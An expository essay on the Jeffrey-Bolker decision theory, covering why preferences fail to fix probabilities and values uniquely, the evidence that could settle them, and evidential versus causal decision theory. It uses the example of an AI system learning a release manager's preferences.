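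The ranking can determine more about probabilities when propositions are equally desirable. A proposition as desirable as the certain one has V = 0, so 1 + cV is 1 and its probability does not change. This is why the release has a probability of 0.5 of shipping this week in both versions. More generally, two equally desirable propositions have the same 1 + cV, so the ratio of their probabilities is fixed. In the example with five possible outcomes for a release, Wednesday and Thursday were equally desirable and had probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, so Thursday is 1.5 times as probable as Wednesday under every pair of P and V that fits the manager's ranking.

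Preferences can also determine which of two unequally desirable propositions is more probable. In the same example, Monday had a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 2, Thursday had 0.3 and 1, and cancellation was the worst outcome, with a desirability of −4. The desirabilities of 2 and −4 keep c between −1/2 and 1/4, and throughout that range Thursday is more than 2.5 times as probable as Monday. But preferences don't determine whether Monday is more probable than cancellation. Both started at 0.1, but c = 0.2 gives Monday 0.14 and cancellation 0.02, while c = −0.2 gives them 0.06 and 0.18.

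Joyce calls a comparison of probability "manifest" if all the fitting pairs agree on it. For example, anyone who knew all the manager's preferences could work out that she is more confident of Thursday than of Monday. He proves that her preferences constrain the other comparisons so little that they could be perfectly coherent while her beliefs broke the laws of probability. She could think X more likely than Y and also not-X more likely than not-Y, and none of her preferences would show it.

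A nonzero c can easily reverse which of two propositions is more probable. In the release example, a bug had probability 0.5 and a clean release this week had 0.25, but with c = 1/4 the bug has 0.3125 and the clean release has 0.375. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a theorem by Villegas that two probability functions on an infinite domain are identical if they put all propositions in the same order. Every value of c other than 0 therefore changes the order somewhere.

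Changing the scale also changes the relative sizes of differences in desirability. On the old scale, the step from a clean late release (1) to a clean release this week (2) is half as large as the step from −1 to 1. On the new scale, the first step is a quarter as large as the second. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, by contrast, preserves the ratios between differences. So a learner can't infer from a ranking of propositions that one improvement matters twice as much to the manager as another.

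Changing the scale does preserve the cross-ratio of four desirabilities. Measured from −1, the best case is 3 units away and the second best is 2, a ratio of 1.5. Measured from −2, the distances are 4 and 3, a ratio of 1.33. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the cross-ratio, 1.125. On the new scale the two ratios are 1.25 and 1.11, and dividing them gives 1.125 again. A photograph of four posts along a straight fence also preserves their cross-ratio, although it distorts the distances between them. Because the cross-ratio is fixed, choosing three desirabilities within the limits on c determines all the others, whereas in Savage's theory two are enough.

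Watching the manager learn things doesn't help identify her probabilities and values. If she follows the standard rule for revising her numbers after learning E, she ranks each proposition A by the desirability of "A and E". All the fitting pairs put those conjunctions in the same order, so they still give the same preferences after she learns any proposition in her algebra.

### Propositions as arrows

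Demski and another alignment researcher, Scott Garrabrant, illustrate most of this with a picture. Each proposition is drawn as an arrow that starts at a fixed point and runs a distance P to the right and Q upward, or downward if Q is negative. The arrow's slope, Q/P, is the proposition's desirability, so the arrows for better propositions point more steeply upward. The certain proposition is a horizontal arrow of length 1. If A and B are incompatible, their P values add and so do their Q values, so we get the arrow for "A or B" by placing the arrow for B at the tip of the arrow for A. Its direction lies between theirs, as the averaging axiom requires.

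The ranking depends only on the order of the arrows' directions, so we can stretch, skew or rotate the whole drawing without changing the ranking. A mirror image would reverse the order, and the condition ad − bc > 0 rules it out. The arrows must also still point right, because an arrow pointing left would represent a negative probability.

Changing c moves each arrow's tip sideways by c times its height. With c = 1/4, the tip of "R and not-B" moves from (0.25, 0.5) to (0.375, 0.5), and the tip of "R and B" moves from (0.25, −0.5) to (0.125, −0.5). The arrow for R is horizontal, so it doesn't move. Arrows that point in the same direction grow or shrink by the same factor, which preserves the ratio of their probabilities.

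Bolker described the same geometry in his 1998 slides, using the space of all combinations of P and Q. Any combination that is positive for every possible proposition can serve as a probability once we scale it properly. If only P and its multiples qualify, the theory has what he called "classic" uniqueness, and otherwise it has "weird" uniqueness.

Demski illustrates a rotation with a traveler at a fork. In one world, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In the other, the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. The traveler thinks the worlds are equally likely, is equally likely to take either path, and regards the choice of path as independent of the world. Rotating all the arrows upward by 30 degrees removes this independence. The world with the golden city now has a probability of about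 25% if the traveler goes left and 69% if the traveler goes right, so going left looks like evidence that the city isn't there. The traveler should still go left, because the rotation has also made the city much more valuable.

Vladimir Nesov had made the underlying observation in 2009. Adding a constant to all the values doesn't change a ranking, so we can make them all positive. Adding 3 to the manager's values gives 5, 4, 2 and 1. Multiplying these by her probabilities and rescaling to add up to 1 gives 0.42, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.08. Formally, these weights are also a probability distribution, the same P' that we get with c = 1/3. Nesov concluded that probability and value play equal roles in a preference, and that choosing a prior probability is part of specifying what one prefers.

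He also showed that probabilities and values aren't freely interchangeable. If three incompatible propositions are equally probable and someone prefers the first to the second, she must prefer "the first or the third" to "the second or the third", whatever values we assign. If she instead prefers "the second or the third", she can't consider all three equally probable. A ranking thus contains information about beliefs, but mixed with information about values in a way that leaves one number, c, undetermined.

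### Risk-neutral probabilities

Financial traders make a similar exchange between probabilities and values. If a boom and a slump are equally likely next year, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to investors in a slump, then a contract that pays $1 in a slump will cost twice as much as one that pays $1 in a boom. One of the two is certain to pay, so if we ignore interest, they must cost $1 together, about 67 cents for the slump contract and 33 cents for the boom contract. Traders treat 2/3 and 1/3 as probabilities and call them risk-neutral, because each contract's price equals its expected payoff under them. We can't tell from prices alone whether investors think a slump is more likely or value money more during a slump.

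A negative c has the same effect on the manager's numbers. With c = −1/4 and a = 1, the probability of a bug rises to 0.6875, while the desirability of shipping one improves from −2 to −1.33. The comparison with markets makes it more plausible that people can calculate perfectly well with probabilities that are partly values. But if a market has a contract for every state, its prices determine a single set of risk-neutral probabilities, whereas the manager's ranking does not determine a single pair of P and V. Also, an extra dollar can be worth more in some states than in others, so market prices can shift each state's probability separately, but in Bolker's theorem one number determines all the changes.

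A closer match is a trader changing the unit of account, say from dollars to shares in a company. Suppose an asset is worth 1 + V/4 in each of the manager's four cases, so it is worth 1.5 if a clean release ships this week and 0.5 if a bug ships. Its expected worth is 1. In units of this asset, the clean release is worth 2/1.5 = 1.33 and the shipped bug is worth −2/0.5 = −4. The probabilities that give correct prices in the new unit are 0.375, 0.3125, 0.1875 and 0.125. These are the numbers in the table.

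### Too little data?

Sceptics reply that none of this reveals anything deep about belief and value. They argue that a ranking alone is too little data, so it can be split in more than one way into two parts, one of which is labelled "probability". On their view, this freedom does not arise if we first work out what the agent ought to believe from her evidence and the laws of probability.

Bolker and Jeffrey agreed with the first half of this. As Broome reports, they explained that other theories fix probabilities and utilities because they use a richer body of preferences. For example, we could offer the manager a gamble that brings about a clean release this week if a fair coin lands heads and a buggy one if it lands tails. With the first set of numbers the gamble is worth 0, as good as the certain proposition, but with the second it is worth −1.33, as bad as a late release with a bug.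 Her attitude to this gamble alone would let us choose between the two sets. A coin toss inside the algebra would not help, because the proposition "heads and a clean release, or tails and a buggy one" has desirability 0 with either set. The coin doesn't cause the bug, and each half of the proposition keeps its own probability.

Joyce thinks other theories get their uniqueness through "mostly smoke and mirrors". For any two events X and Y, they need two options such that the first option's outcome if X happens is exactly as desirable as the second's if Y happens, and the first's outcome if X doesn't happen is exactly as desirable as the second's if Y doesn't. When X is a disaster and Y a triumph, there is often no plausible way to construct these options. A theory can assume that the manager has preferences about them anyway, but that doesn't let a learner observe those preferences.

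Even a theorem that gives a unique P leaves some freedom. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes an agent, Bayesia, whose preferences fit only one probability function if she maximizes expected utility, but fit other degrees of belief if the rule for combining belief and utility changes too. For example, her beliefs might run from 1 to 10, with a rule that converts them to probabilities before using them. This seems less troubling than Bolker's result, since a learner can exclude these alternatives by insisting on the usual expected-utility rule. In Bolker's case, every alternative already follows Jeffrey's formula, so insisting on that formula excludes none of them.

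According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this lack of uniqueness may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. Many of them hold that behavior reveals only preferences, so a theory that can't recover even the order of someone's probabilities looks defective to them. Joyce argues instead that people have beliefs their preferences don't reveal. Otherwise, someone with moderate desires couldn't have an opinion about which of two very unequal outcomes was more likely, but would acquire one if her desires became more intense. A Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could have no opinions about likelihood, though such a person can still think some events improbable.

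Joyce's argument seems right, and it supports the sceptics up to a point. The manager may well have a definite degree of belief that there is a bug, which is compatible with Bolker's theorem. But the theorem shows that a learner can't work out that degree of belief from her ranking of propositions, so the learner will need other evidence, such as what she says about likelihoods.

### Her values and someone else's probabilities

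None of this matters as long as the learner only has to predict what the manager would choose, or to choose as she would, because every fitting pair gives the same answer. The trouble begins when an AI system combines her desirabilities with better probabilities than hers, which is one of the main reasons for wanting its help. (Combining one person's values with another's beliefs causes similar trouble in groups.)

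Suppose the system has analyzed the code and gives a serious bug a probability of 0.3, whether or not the release ships. With the first set of desirabilities, shipping is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.8 and waiting is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, so the system ships. With the second set, shipping is worth 0.7 × 1.33 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.27 and waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−1.33) = 0.16, so it waits. The first set favors shipping whenever the probability of a bug is below 1/2, and the second only when it is below 1/6. Both sets fit the manager's ranking equally well, so the system cannot learn which threshold is hers by asking which propositions she prefers, however many questions it asks.

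The system can sometimes get around this by describing its findings and asking whether, if they are correct, she would rather the release shipped. Her answer compares two propositions in her algebra, which all the fitting pairs rank the same way. But it depends on her own view of what the findings imply about the bug. If she misreads them, the system can't correct her mistake without first separating her beliefs from her values.

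## What further evidence would fix probabilities and values

A complete record of how the manager ranks propositions does not determine her unit of desirability or one other number, c. This number sets how far her probabilities can change, with offsetting changes in her values, without altering her ranking. Since only c is missing, a learner may need little more information to find it. Decision theorists have suggested several additions to Bolker's theory that would determine c, and these additions differ greatly in what they require of her.

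### Values without limits

One way to fix the probabilities without new data is to assume that the manager's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. The new probabilities must be positive, so 1 + cV(A) must be positive for every possible proposition A. A positive c violates this for any A with V(A) below −1/c, and a negative c violates it for any A with V(A) above −1/c. Since the desirabilities have no limits, such propositions exist for every nonzero c, so c must be 0.

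Desirability can be unlimited and still grow slowly as propositions become less probable. In one of Broome's examples, propositions are regions of a line segment of length one, and the value at a distance x from the left end is log x − log(1 − x). With natural logarithms, the better half of the segment has a desirability of 1.4, the best thousandth 7.9 and the best millionth 14.8. The corresponding bad regions have the same desirabilities with a minus sign.

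Jeffrey gave a necessary and sufficient condition for preferences to be like this, but Broome finds it "intuitively opaque" and thinks it would be a large coincidence if everyone met it. The St. Petersburg paradox is another problem. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require the manager to rank such an artificial gamble, but she might think that someone could really offer her one. The news that she will play it would be infinitely good, which the averaging axiom forbids. So if her values have no upper limit, she must be certain that nobody will ever offer her such a gamble, which seems a strange thing to conclude from one's values.

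No finite set of answers could show that her values are unlimited, but a learner can use a weaker form of the argument. Suppose that on the scale where the four cases of the release run from −2 to 2, she ranks some very unlikely proposition at 100 and another at −100. Then c must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and the probability of a serious bug between 0.4925 and 0.5075. Questions about extreme propositions can thus determine the probabilities of ordinary ones almost completely, though the probabilities of the extreme propositions themselves could still be anything from almost zero to almost twice the original figures.

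### Which of two things is likelier

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), Joyce proposes to get around the problem of non-uniqueness by starting from two rankings, an idea Jeffrey had suggested in 1974. One ranks propositions by how much the manager prefers them, and the other by how probable she finds them. Some axioms govern each ranking separately, and others connect them. For instance, if Wednesday and Thursday are equally desirable and she would rather hear "Thursday or canceled" than "Wednesday or canceled", she should also find Thursday more probable.

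The second ranking helps because the new probability of a proposition is P + cQ, so a judgment that one proposition is more probable than another limits c whenever their weighted values differ. If the manager finds a bug more likely than a clean release this week, then 0.5 − 0.75c is greater than 0.25 + 0.5c, so c is below 0.2. Comparisons with coin tosses are more convenient, because she doesn't care how a coin lands and its probabilities are the same in every fitting pair. Three tosses have eight equally likely results. If she finds a bug more likely than getting one of three named results, but less likely than getting one of five, c is between −1/6 and 1/6. If she finds it exactly as likely as heads on a single toss, c is 0.

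In *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, the philosopher Edward Elliott points out that Joyce's axioms for the second ranking are strong enough to determine P by themselves, whatever the person prefers. Joyce's theorem therefore gets beliefs from judgments of probability rather than from preferences, and then uses the preferences to find V.

A smaller set of judgments may not be enough to fix the probabilities. In Elliott's example, one person gives three possibilities probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and another gives them 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Both rank all combinations of the three in the same order of probability. But to make up for losing a prize worth 1 in the most likely case, the first person needs a prize worth 3 in the least likely case, while the second needs one worth 4. Elliott proves that, under certain conditions, preferences and judgments of probability together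 determine a unique P even when the judgments alone do not.

He uses this theorem to explain what it means for one thing to be three times as probable as another. On his account, a feature of the numbers is meaningful if it is the same in every representation of the person's preferences. Ratios of probabilities meet this condition in his theorem, partly because of the role probabilities play in choice. He compares them to ratios of densities, which make sense because of how density relates to mass and volume. In Bolker's theory, which relies on preferences alone, only some probability ratios meet the condition, such as those between equally desirable propositions.

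### Conditional plans

A learner could keep asking the manager for rankings but include conditional plans, such as shipping if there is no bug and waiting if there is one. People have preferences about such plans. Bradley's *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals* (1998) proves that if rational preferences cover conditionals as well as ordinary propositions, they determine P completely and V up to the choice of zero and unit. His book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* includes conditionals in a more general theory that builds on Bolker's and Joyce's theorems.

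In Bradley's theory, the desirability of a plan is the average of what it yields in each case, weighted by how probable the case is now. With the manager's original numbers, the plan to ship a clean release and hold back a buggy one is worth

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5

Compare this with the news that, as it happens, either a clean release ships or a buggy one waits. By Jeffrey's formula, this proposition is worth (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.5, so she is indifferent between the plan and the news. With the numbers for c = 1/4, she is not:

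V'(plan) = 0.6875 × 1.33 + 0.3125 × (−1.33) = 0.5

V'(news) = (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.5625 = 0.44

On the second set of numbers, the news is slightly unfavorable because it raises the probability of a bug from 0.3125 to 0.33, while the plan does not change that probability. Of all the pairs that fit her ranking of ordinary propositions, only the one with c = 0 makes her indifferent between the plan and the news.

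The example also shows why Bradley has to give up the standard logic of conditionals. In that logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. On that reading, the plan and the news are the same proposition, so nobody could rank one above the other. Bradley instead accepts Adams' thesis that the probability of "if A then B" is the probability of B given A. David Lewis and others proved that, except in trivial cases, conditionals cannot satisfy this thesis if they obey the ordinary logic of propositions. Many philosophers concluded that the thesis is false. In his 2006 paper, Bradley keeps it because it fits how people reason with conditionals, and he rejects the ordinary logic for them.

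Bradley's proof in that paper also needs strong assumptions. There must be plenty of propositions that behave like fair coins and don't affect how the agent feels about anything else. Following Frank Ramsey, he uses these to define a prospect halfway between two others. For any two propositions, there must also be some further circumstance that would make the first exactly as desirable as the second. For example, something would have to make losing all the customers' data as good as a clean release. Bradley thinks this condition only makes the proof easier. He also assumes that for any two prospects there is a third whose desirability is their sum, so there is no limit on how good or bad prospects can be. He says a more complicated proof could avoid this assumption, but his proof relies on something very close to the unlimited values that would have settled c without any conditionals.

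People think about conditional plans all the time, which helps a learner. But the informative comparison, between the plan and the news, is subtle. Few managers could say which they prefer, or even see that the two are different.

### Gambles

In Savage's theory, preferences over gambles determine a unique P. Suppose the manager can choose between a bonus if the release contains a bug and the same bonus if a coin lands heads. If she is indifferent, she apparently gives the bug a probability of 1/2.

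But the theory also needs preferences over gambles that could not exist, such as Broome's coin toss that determines the weather. The manager would have to rank things she believes impossible, and a learner could never observe her acting on those preferences. *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* raises the further difficulty that two different acts can never have the same outcome if outcomes are complete enough to include their own history, because each outcome would include the act she chose.

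The bet on the bug escapes these objections, since a company could easily pay such a bonus. But inferring her probability from it assumes that the bonus is worth the same to her with or without a bug. If a bug would cost her the usual pay rise, the bonus might be worth twice as much to her in that case, and then her indifference would show that she gives the bug a probability of 1/3. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, also by Elliott, shows that if the value of a prize may depend in any way on the state in which it arrives, any P that gives nonzero probability to the same states can account for the same preferences.

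Making the bet real doesn't remove the problem. "She takes the bet on the bug" is one more proposition, and every pair that fits her ranking puts it in the same place. Under the pairs with other values of c, she is indifferent because the bonus is worth more in one case than in the other and her taking the bet is itself evidence about the bug. A learner can reject these explanations only by making assumptions that her preferences don't prove. The assumptions are reasonable for a small bonus, and *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* suggests that bets would need few such constraints to reveal beliefs. But the value of c still depends on these assumptions, so they need their own defense.

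According to the same essay, a learner can infer much less about a person's probabilities and values if it observes only choices between acts. Suppose the manager can only ship or wait, and neither act settles whether there is a bug. Her choices then depend only on the overall desirability of each act. Someone certain that there was a bug could make the same choices, if that person assigned the right values to shipping and waiting with a bug. The gap narrows to a single number only if the learner has the manager's ranking of everything, including things she can't bring about.

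### Is there anything left to find?

Perhaps there is no unique pair of probabilities and values for the learner to find. Elliott uses "constructivism" for the view that preferences are fundamental and probabilities only describe patterns in them. A constructivist can accept Bolker's theorem and treat as real only what all the fitting pairs share, such as the ratios between weighted values. The remaining differences between pairs are just notation. A comment in the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* makes the milder claim that the non-uniqueness is a built-in form of imprecision.

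On the constructivist view, there is no fact about whether the manager gives a bug a probability of 0.3 or 0.5, or about which of the two sets of desirabilities is hers. Yet a system that trusts its own estimate of 0.3 would ship if it used one set and wait if it used the other. The view is hard to believe if she has been telling colleagues all week that the bug is a toss-up.

Realists hold that degrees of belief are real psychological states that help to cause preferences. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda (2000) argued that fitting a probability function is not the same as having probabilities. The argument used a case like that of Bayesia, whose preferences also fit beliefs that run from 1 to 10. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg give the analogy of a bank machine, which we could represent as a human teller with a tireless work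 ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, a perfect maximizer of expected utility, acquires Moriarty's beliefs and values but keeps his own preferences. A representation theorem would give him the same P and V as before, and both would be wrong.

Meacham and Weisberg add that belief is connected to perception, memory and emotion, among other things, as well as to preference, so it would be arbitrary to define it by just one of them. Emotions can also lead people to act against their beliefs. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Similarly, if the manager once shipped a disastrous bug, she may hold back releases she believes are safe, and a learner that relies only on her preferences will wrongly infer that she thinks they are risky.

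Realists must still say which differences between representations are only notation. Writing 50 percent instead of 0.5, for example, doesn't change a person's beliefs. Elliott allows much stranger notations, but in the simplest cases each old number must always turn into the same new one, as when we convert feet to meters, and the new numbers must play the same role in a matching theory of choice. Bolker's transformation fails this test because the manager's four cases all had probability 1/4, and with c = 1/4 they get four different probabilities, from 0.125 to 0.375. So if we accept Elliott's test, the two sets of numbers describe two different states of mind, at most one of which is hers. A learner then has good reason to look for hers using evidence other than her preferences.

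### One probability is enough

Once a learner accepts such evidence, it needs surprisingly little. Suppose it has found some pair P and V that fits the manager's ranking, and then learns from another source that her actual degree of belief in a proposition A is p. Since the new probability is P(A) + cQ(A),

c = [p − P(A)] / Q(A)

In the original numbers, a bug has P(B) = 0.5 and Q(B) = −0.75. If the learner finds out that her actual probability for a bug is 0.5, then c = 0 / (−0.75) = 0, and all her other probabilities and desirabilities are fixed, apart from the unit of desirability.

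The learner reaches the same result from any fitting pair. If it had started with the second set, where P(B) = 0.3125 and Q(B) is again −0.75, the same answer would give c = 0.1875 / (−0.75) = −0.25. This value of c changes the probability of a clean release this week from 0.375 back to 0.25 and its desirability from 1.33 back to 2.

The proposition must not be neutral in value. The release as a whole has desirability 0, so its probability of shipping this week is 0.5 whatever c is, and asking the manager about it reveals nothing about c. More generally, an error in p causes a larger error in c the closer Q(A) is to 0. An error of 0.01 in the probability of a bug changes c by about 0.013. One rare kind of shipped bug, with a probability of 0.01 and a desirability of −2, has a Q of −0.02, so the same error changes c by 0.5. A learner should therefore ask about something that matters to the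 manager and is reasonably likely.

Accuracy matters because c affects what a system should do with its own estimate of the risk. The table shows how her degree of belief in a bug changes the point at which a system that adopts her values should stop shipping. Her ranking of propositions is the same in every row.

| Her probability of a bug | c | The system should ship if its own probability of a bug is below |
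|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

If she says 0.45 when her real degree of belief is 0.5, the system will wait in some cases where shipping would be better by her values. That mistake is tolerable and much smaller than the one it could make with no measurement.

The measurement doesn't have to be a probability she states. Elliott's *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (2024) divides the main approaches to measuring belief into epistemic and decision-theoretic ones, and a learner can combine them. Information about the strength of her values would also be enough. Suppose she could reliably say that getting a clean release this week instead of later matters half as much to her as getting a clean late release instead of a buggy late one. Then c would again have to be 0.

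The learner can use a second probability to check the first. Suppose the manager says that a bug has a probability of 0.5 and a clean release this week has one of 0.375. The first answer implies that c is 0 and the second that it is 0.25, so no pair of probabilities and values that fits her preferences agrees with both. The gap is too large to come from rounding. Either she has misreported her confidence or something other than her beliefs and values, such as the memory of that disastrous release, is affecting her preferences. The learner should find out which before it acts on her behalf. The same check is possible with a language model that states probabilities.

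## Good news and good choices

Desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and the news that someone will do something can be welcome for reasons unrelated to the effects of doing it. A learner that has the manager's probabilities and desirabilities may therefore need to do more than find her most desirable act to work out what she should do. Philosophers call the policy of choosing the most desirable act evidential decision theory, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarizes it as "Choose the action with the best news value." Jeffrey intended his theory to guide decisions in this way, but many philosophers think the policy confuses signs of a good outcome with causes of one.

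### A twin who thinks like you

Broome explains the dispute with an example from David Lewis. You and your twin each have to act nice or nasty. Neither of you can influence the other, and each of you cares only about your own payoff. The table shows your payoffs.

| | Your twin acts nice | Your twin acts nasty |
|---|---|---|
| You act nice | 5 | 0 |
| You act nasty | 7 | 1 |

You and your twin think very much alike, so what you do is evidence of what she will do. Broome says only that you will probably act alike. Suppose the chance is 0.9 whichever way you act. If we treat the payoffs as desirabilities, Jeffrey's formula gives

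V(you act nice) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5

V(you act nasty) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6

Acting nice is much better news, because it means that your twin is probably nice too. But acting nasty gets you 7 instead of 5 if she is nice, and 1 instead of 0 if she is nasty. Broome thinks most people would conclude that a self-interested person should act nasty. Causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they would cause, supports this conclusion.

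Broome argues that such situations are common. A worker who joins a union pays dues, but would get the benefits it wins even without joining. Since the worker resembles the other workers, though, joining is evidence that many of them will join. A government that expands the money supply raises employment if the public didn't expect it, and causes only inflation if the public did. Since the public usually predicts correctly, not expanding the money supply is better news, although expanding it gives the better result whatever the public expects.

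The government's problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, which started the debate when the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A reliable predictor put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. You may also take an open box containing $1,000. Taking only the closed box is better news, because it suggests the $1 million is there, but taking both pays $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains.

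### Which division into cases is right

One possible correction is to give each case the same probability whichever act you choose, as Savage's theory does. Let p be the probability that your twin acts nice. Acting nice is then worth 5p, and acting nasty is worth 7p + (1 − p), or 6p + 1, so acting nasty is better by p + 1 whatever p is.

But we could also divide the possibilities into "you and your twin act alike" and "you act differently". The probability that you act alike is 0.9, so the same method gives

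acting nice = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5

acting nasty = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6

Now acting nice is better. Both divisions cover every possibility, and nothing about the situation has changed. Jeffrey's formula avoids this problem because it is partition invariant. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) counts this invariance as the merit of the evidential approach. A causal theory that uses fixed probabilities must specify which division is right.

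The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that Lewis's answer was to use only what he called dependency hypotheses. Each one states in full how the things you care about do and don't depend causally on what you do now. The relevant part of one could be "My twin will be nice whatever I do", but not "We act alike", because you have some control over whether "We act alike" is true. If your twin is going to be nice, you make it true by being nice and false by being nasty.

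Another answer is to ask how likely each case would be if you performed the act. If you acted nice, you and your twin would act alike exactly when she was going to be nice, so the probability of acting alike would be p. If you acted nasty, it would be 1 − p. With these probabilities, acting nice is worth 5p and acting nasty is worth 6p + 1 under either division. Causal theories can therefore be partition invariant too, but they need information about what depends on what. A ranking of propositions by how welcome they are does not contain this information.

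The probabilities of what would happen if you took a given action are hard to specify, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes to base decision theory on structural equation models instead. In these models, an equation gives the value of each variable in terms of its causes. The equation for your twin's act would include the character you share but not your act, so changing your act would not change hers.

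### Following the evidence anyway

Some philosophers, including Terry Horgan and Paul Horwich, accept the evidential answer to Newcomb's problem and would take only the closed box. Their main argument is that people who take only that box end up richer. Twins who act nice also end up richer. If many pairs play the game, those who act nice receive 4.5 on average and those who act nasty receive 1.6.

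Causal theorists reply that these problems reward irrational people. Nine in ten of those who act nice have a nice twin, so they would have received 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4 on average had they acted nasty. Those who act nasty would have received only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average by acting nice. Everyone does better by acting nasty, and nice people come out ahead only because they are more likely to have nice twins. This reply seems right to me about the single choice, though one could still want to be the kind of person who acts nice. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a causal theorist can approve of cultivating such a disposition in advance.

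Ellery Eells defended evidential theory differently, arguing that it favors acting nasty after all. Your act is evidence about your twin only because both acts come from the same beliefs and desires. If you already know your own beliefs and desires, your act gives you no further evidence about hers. Suppose you notice that you are inclined to be nice, and conclude that your twin has a 0.9 chance of being nice whatever you now do. Then V(you act nice) is still 4.5, but V(you act nasty) is 6.4. The defense works only for people who know themselves well. Horwich objected that someone can know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice, in which case her choice is still evidence about her twin. A predictor may also understand how she decides better than she does.

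The evidential rule has a practical advantage. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that an observer can estimate everything the rule requires by watching similar agents in the same situation and recording what they did and how well it turned out. Such records would give the averages of 4.5 and 1.6, but not, by themselves, the 6.4 that nice people could have had, because that figure depends on what happens when someone changes an act without changing its causes.

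### Valuing without deciding

Broome accepts the objection to Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision but keeps the theory as a theory of valuation. You ought to act nasty, yet it would be better for you, in a natural sense, if you acted nice. If you learned that you were going to act nice, you would have good reason to be pleased. Broome therefore distinguishes two senses of "prefer". In the decisional sense, a rational person prefers what she ought to choose, and in the valuational sense, she prefers what would be better. He thinks causal theory can't express the valuational sense.

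Broome admits that valuations exist to supply reasons for decisions, but the connection can be indirect. For example, a government may need to work out how good or bad various prospects are for its people before it considers what anyone should do about them. This is a reasonable defense of desirability, but choosing between nice and nasty still requires another rule, which Broome's account of valuation does not supply.

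### Learning an act and supposing it

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) allows for such a rule by distinguishing a framework, which represents what an agent believes and values, from a decision rule, which selects an act on that basis. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory is a framework. A causal rule can use the same propositions as an evidential one, and the essay mentions causal versions by Joyce and Bradley. Many people nevertheless identify the theory with evidential decision theory because Jeffrey first combined the two.

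The rules differ in what it means to consider an act. Suppose you are equally likely to act nice or nasty. The table compares learning that you act nice with supposing, in the causal sense, that you do.

| Case | Probability now | After learning that you act nice | Supposing that you act nice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both act nice | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| You nice, your twin nasty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
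| You nasty, your twin nice | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Both act nasty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Learning that you act nice eliminates the cases in which you act nasty and scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion. Supposing that you act nice moves the probability of each eliminated case to the most similar case in which you act nice, which is the one where your twin's act is unchanged. The 0.45 for "both act nasty" therefore moves to "you nice, your twin nasty". Acting nice is worth 4.5 if you learn it and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 if you suppose it. Supposing that you act nasty gives 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4, so the causal rule selects acting nasty.

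For a long time, evidential theory had a better representation theorem, Bolker's, than causal theory did. Joyce (1999) removed this advantage in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* with a theorem in Bolker's style about an agent's preferences and beliefs under a supposition. The theorem supports evidential theory if supposing an act means learning of it, and causal theory if it means supposing the act causally. It requires more of the agent than Bolker's does, because she must have preferences and beliefs under suppositions as well as about how things actually are.

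Causal supposition is also in tension with the essay's austerity requirement, which is to leave out whatever the agent considers impossible. Someone who is certain that she will act nice may still need to ask what would happen if she didn't. According to the essay, some causal rules would break a strict version of the requirement, but the result would still be more austere than Savage's theory.

### Does a deliberating agent have probabilities for her own acts?

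The table gave you a 0.5 chance of acting nice. Some philosophers deny that you can have such a probability while you are deciding. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that it would not affect your decision, because you choose the act you like most, however probable it is. Neither your choices nor your preferences among acts could therefore reveal the probability. The only probabilities in Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of an act are those of other things given that act.

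Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds an argument about betting. Suppose the manager prefers shipping to waiting, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she ships. She can take the bet and then ship, so she should be willing to pay any price up to $10. If her betting rate measures her degree of belief, she must be certain that she will ship. Levi argues that waiting is then no longer a serious possibility for her, so she has nothing left to choose between.

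If Spohn and Levi are right, the two acts have no probabilities, and Jeffrey's formula then gives no desirability for "she ships or she waits", or for the certain proposition. Whatever the acts are evidence about must also lack a probability, because having one would imply probabilities for the acts. For example, if you give your twin a 0.7 chance of being nice, then your own chance a of being nice must satisfy 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.7, so a is 0.75.

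In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek considers this spread a reason to reject the thesis. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If the thesis were true, he could have no opinion about how likely she is to worry. He also finds it obvious that someone choosing a drink can think they are more likely to choose red wine than a shot of petrol.

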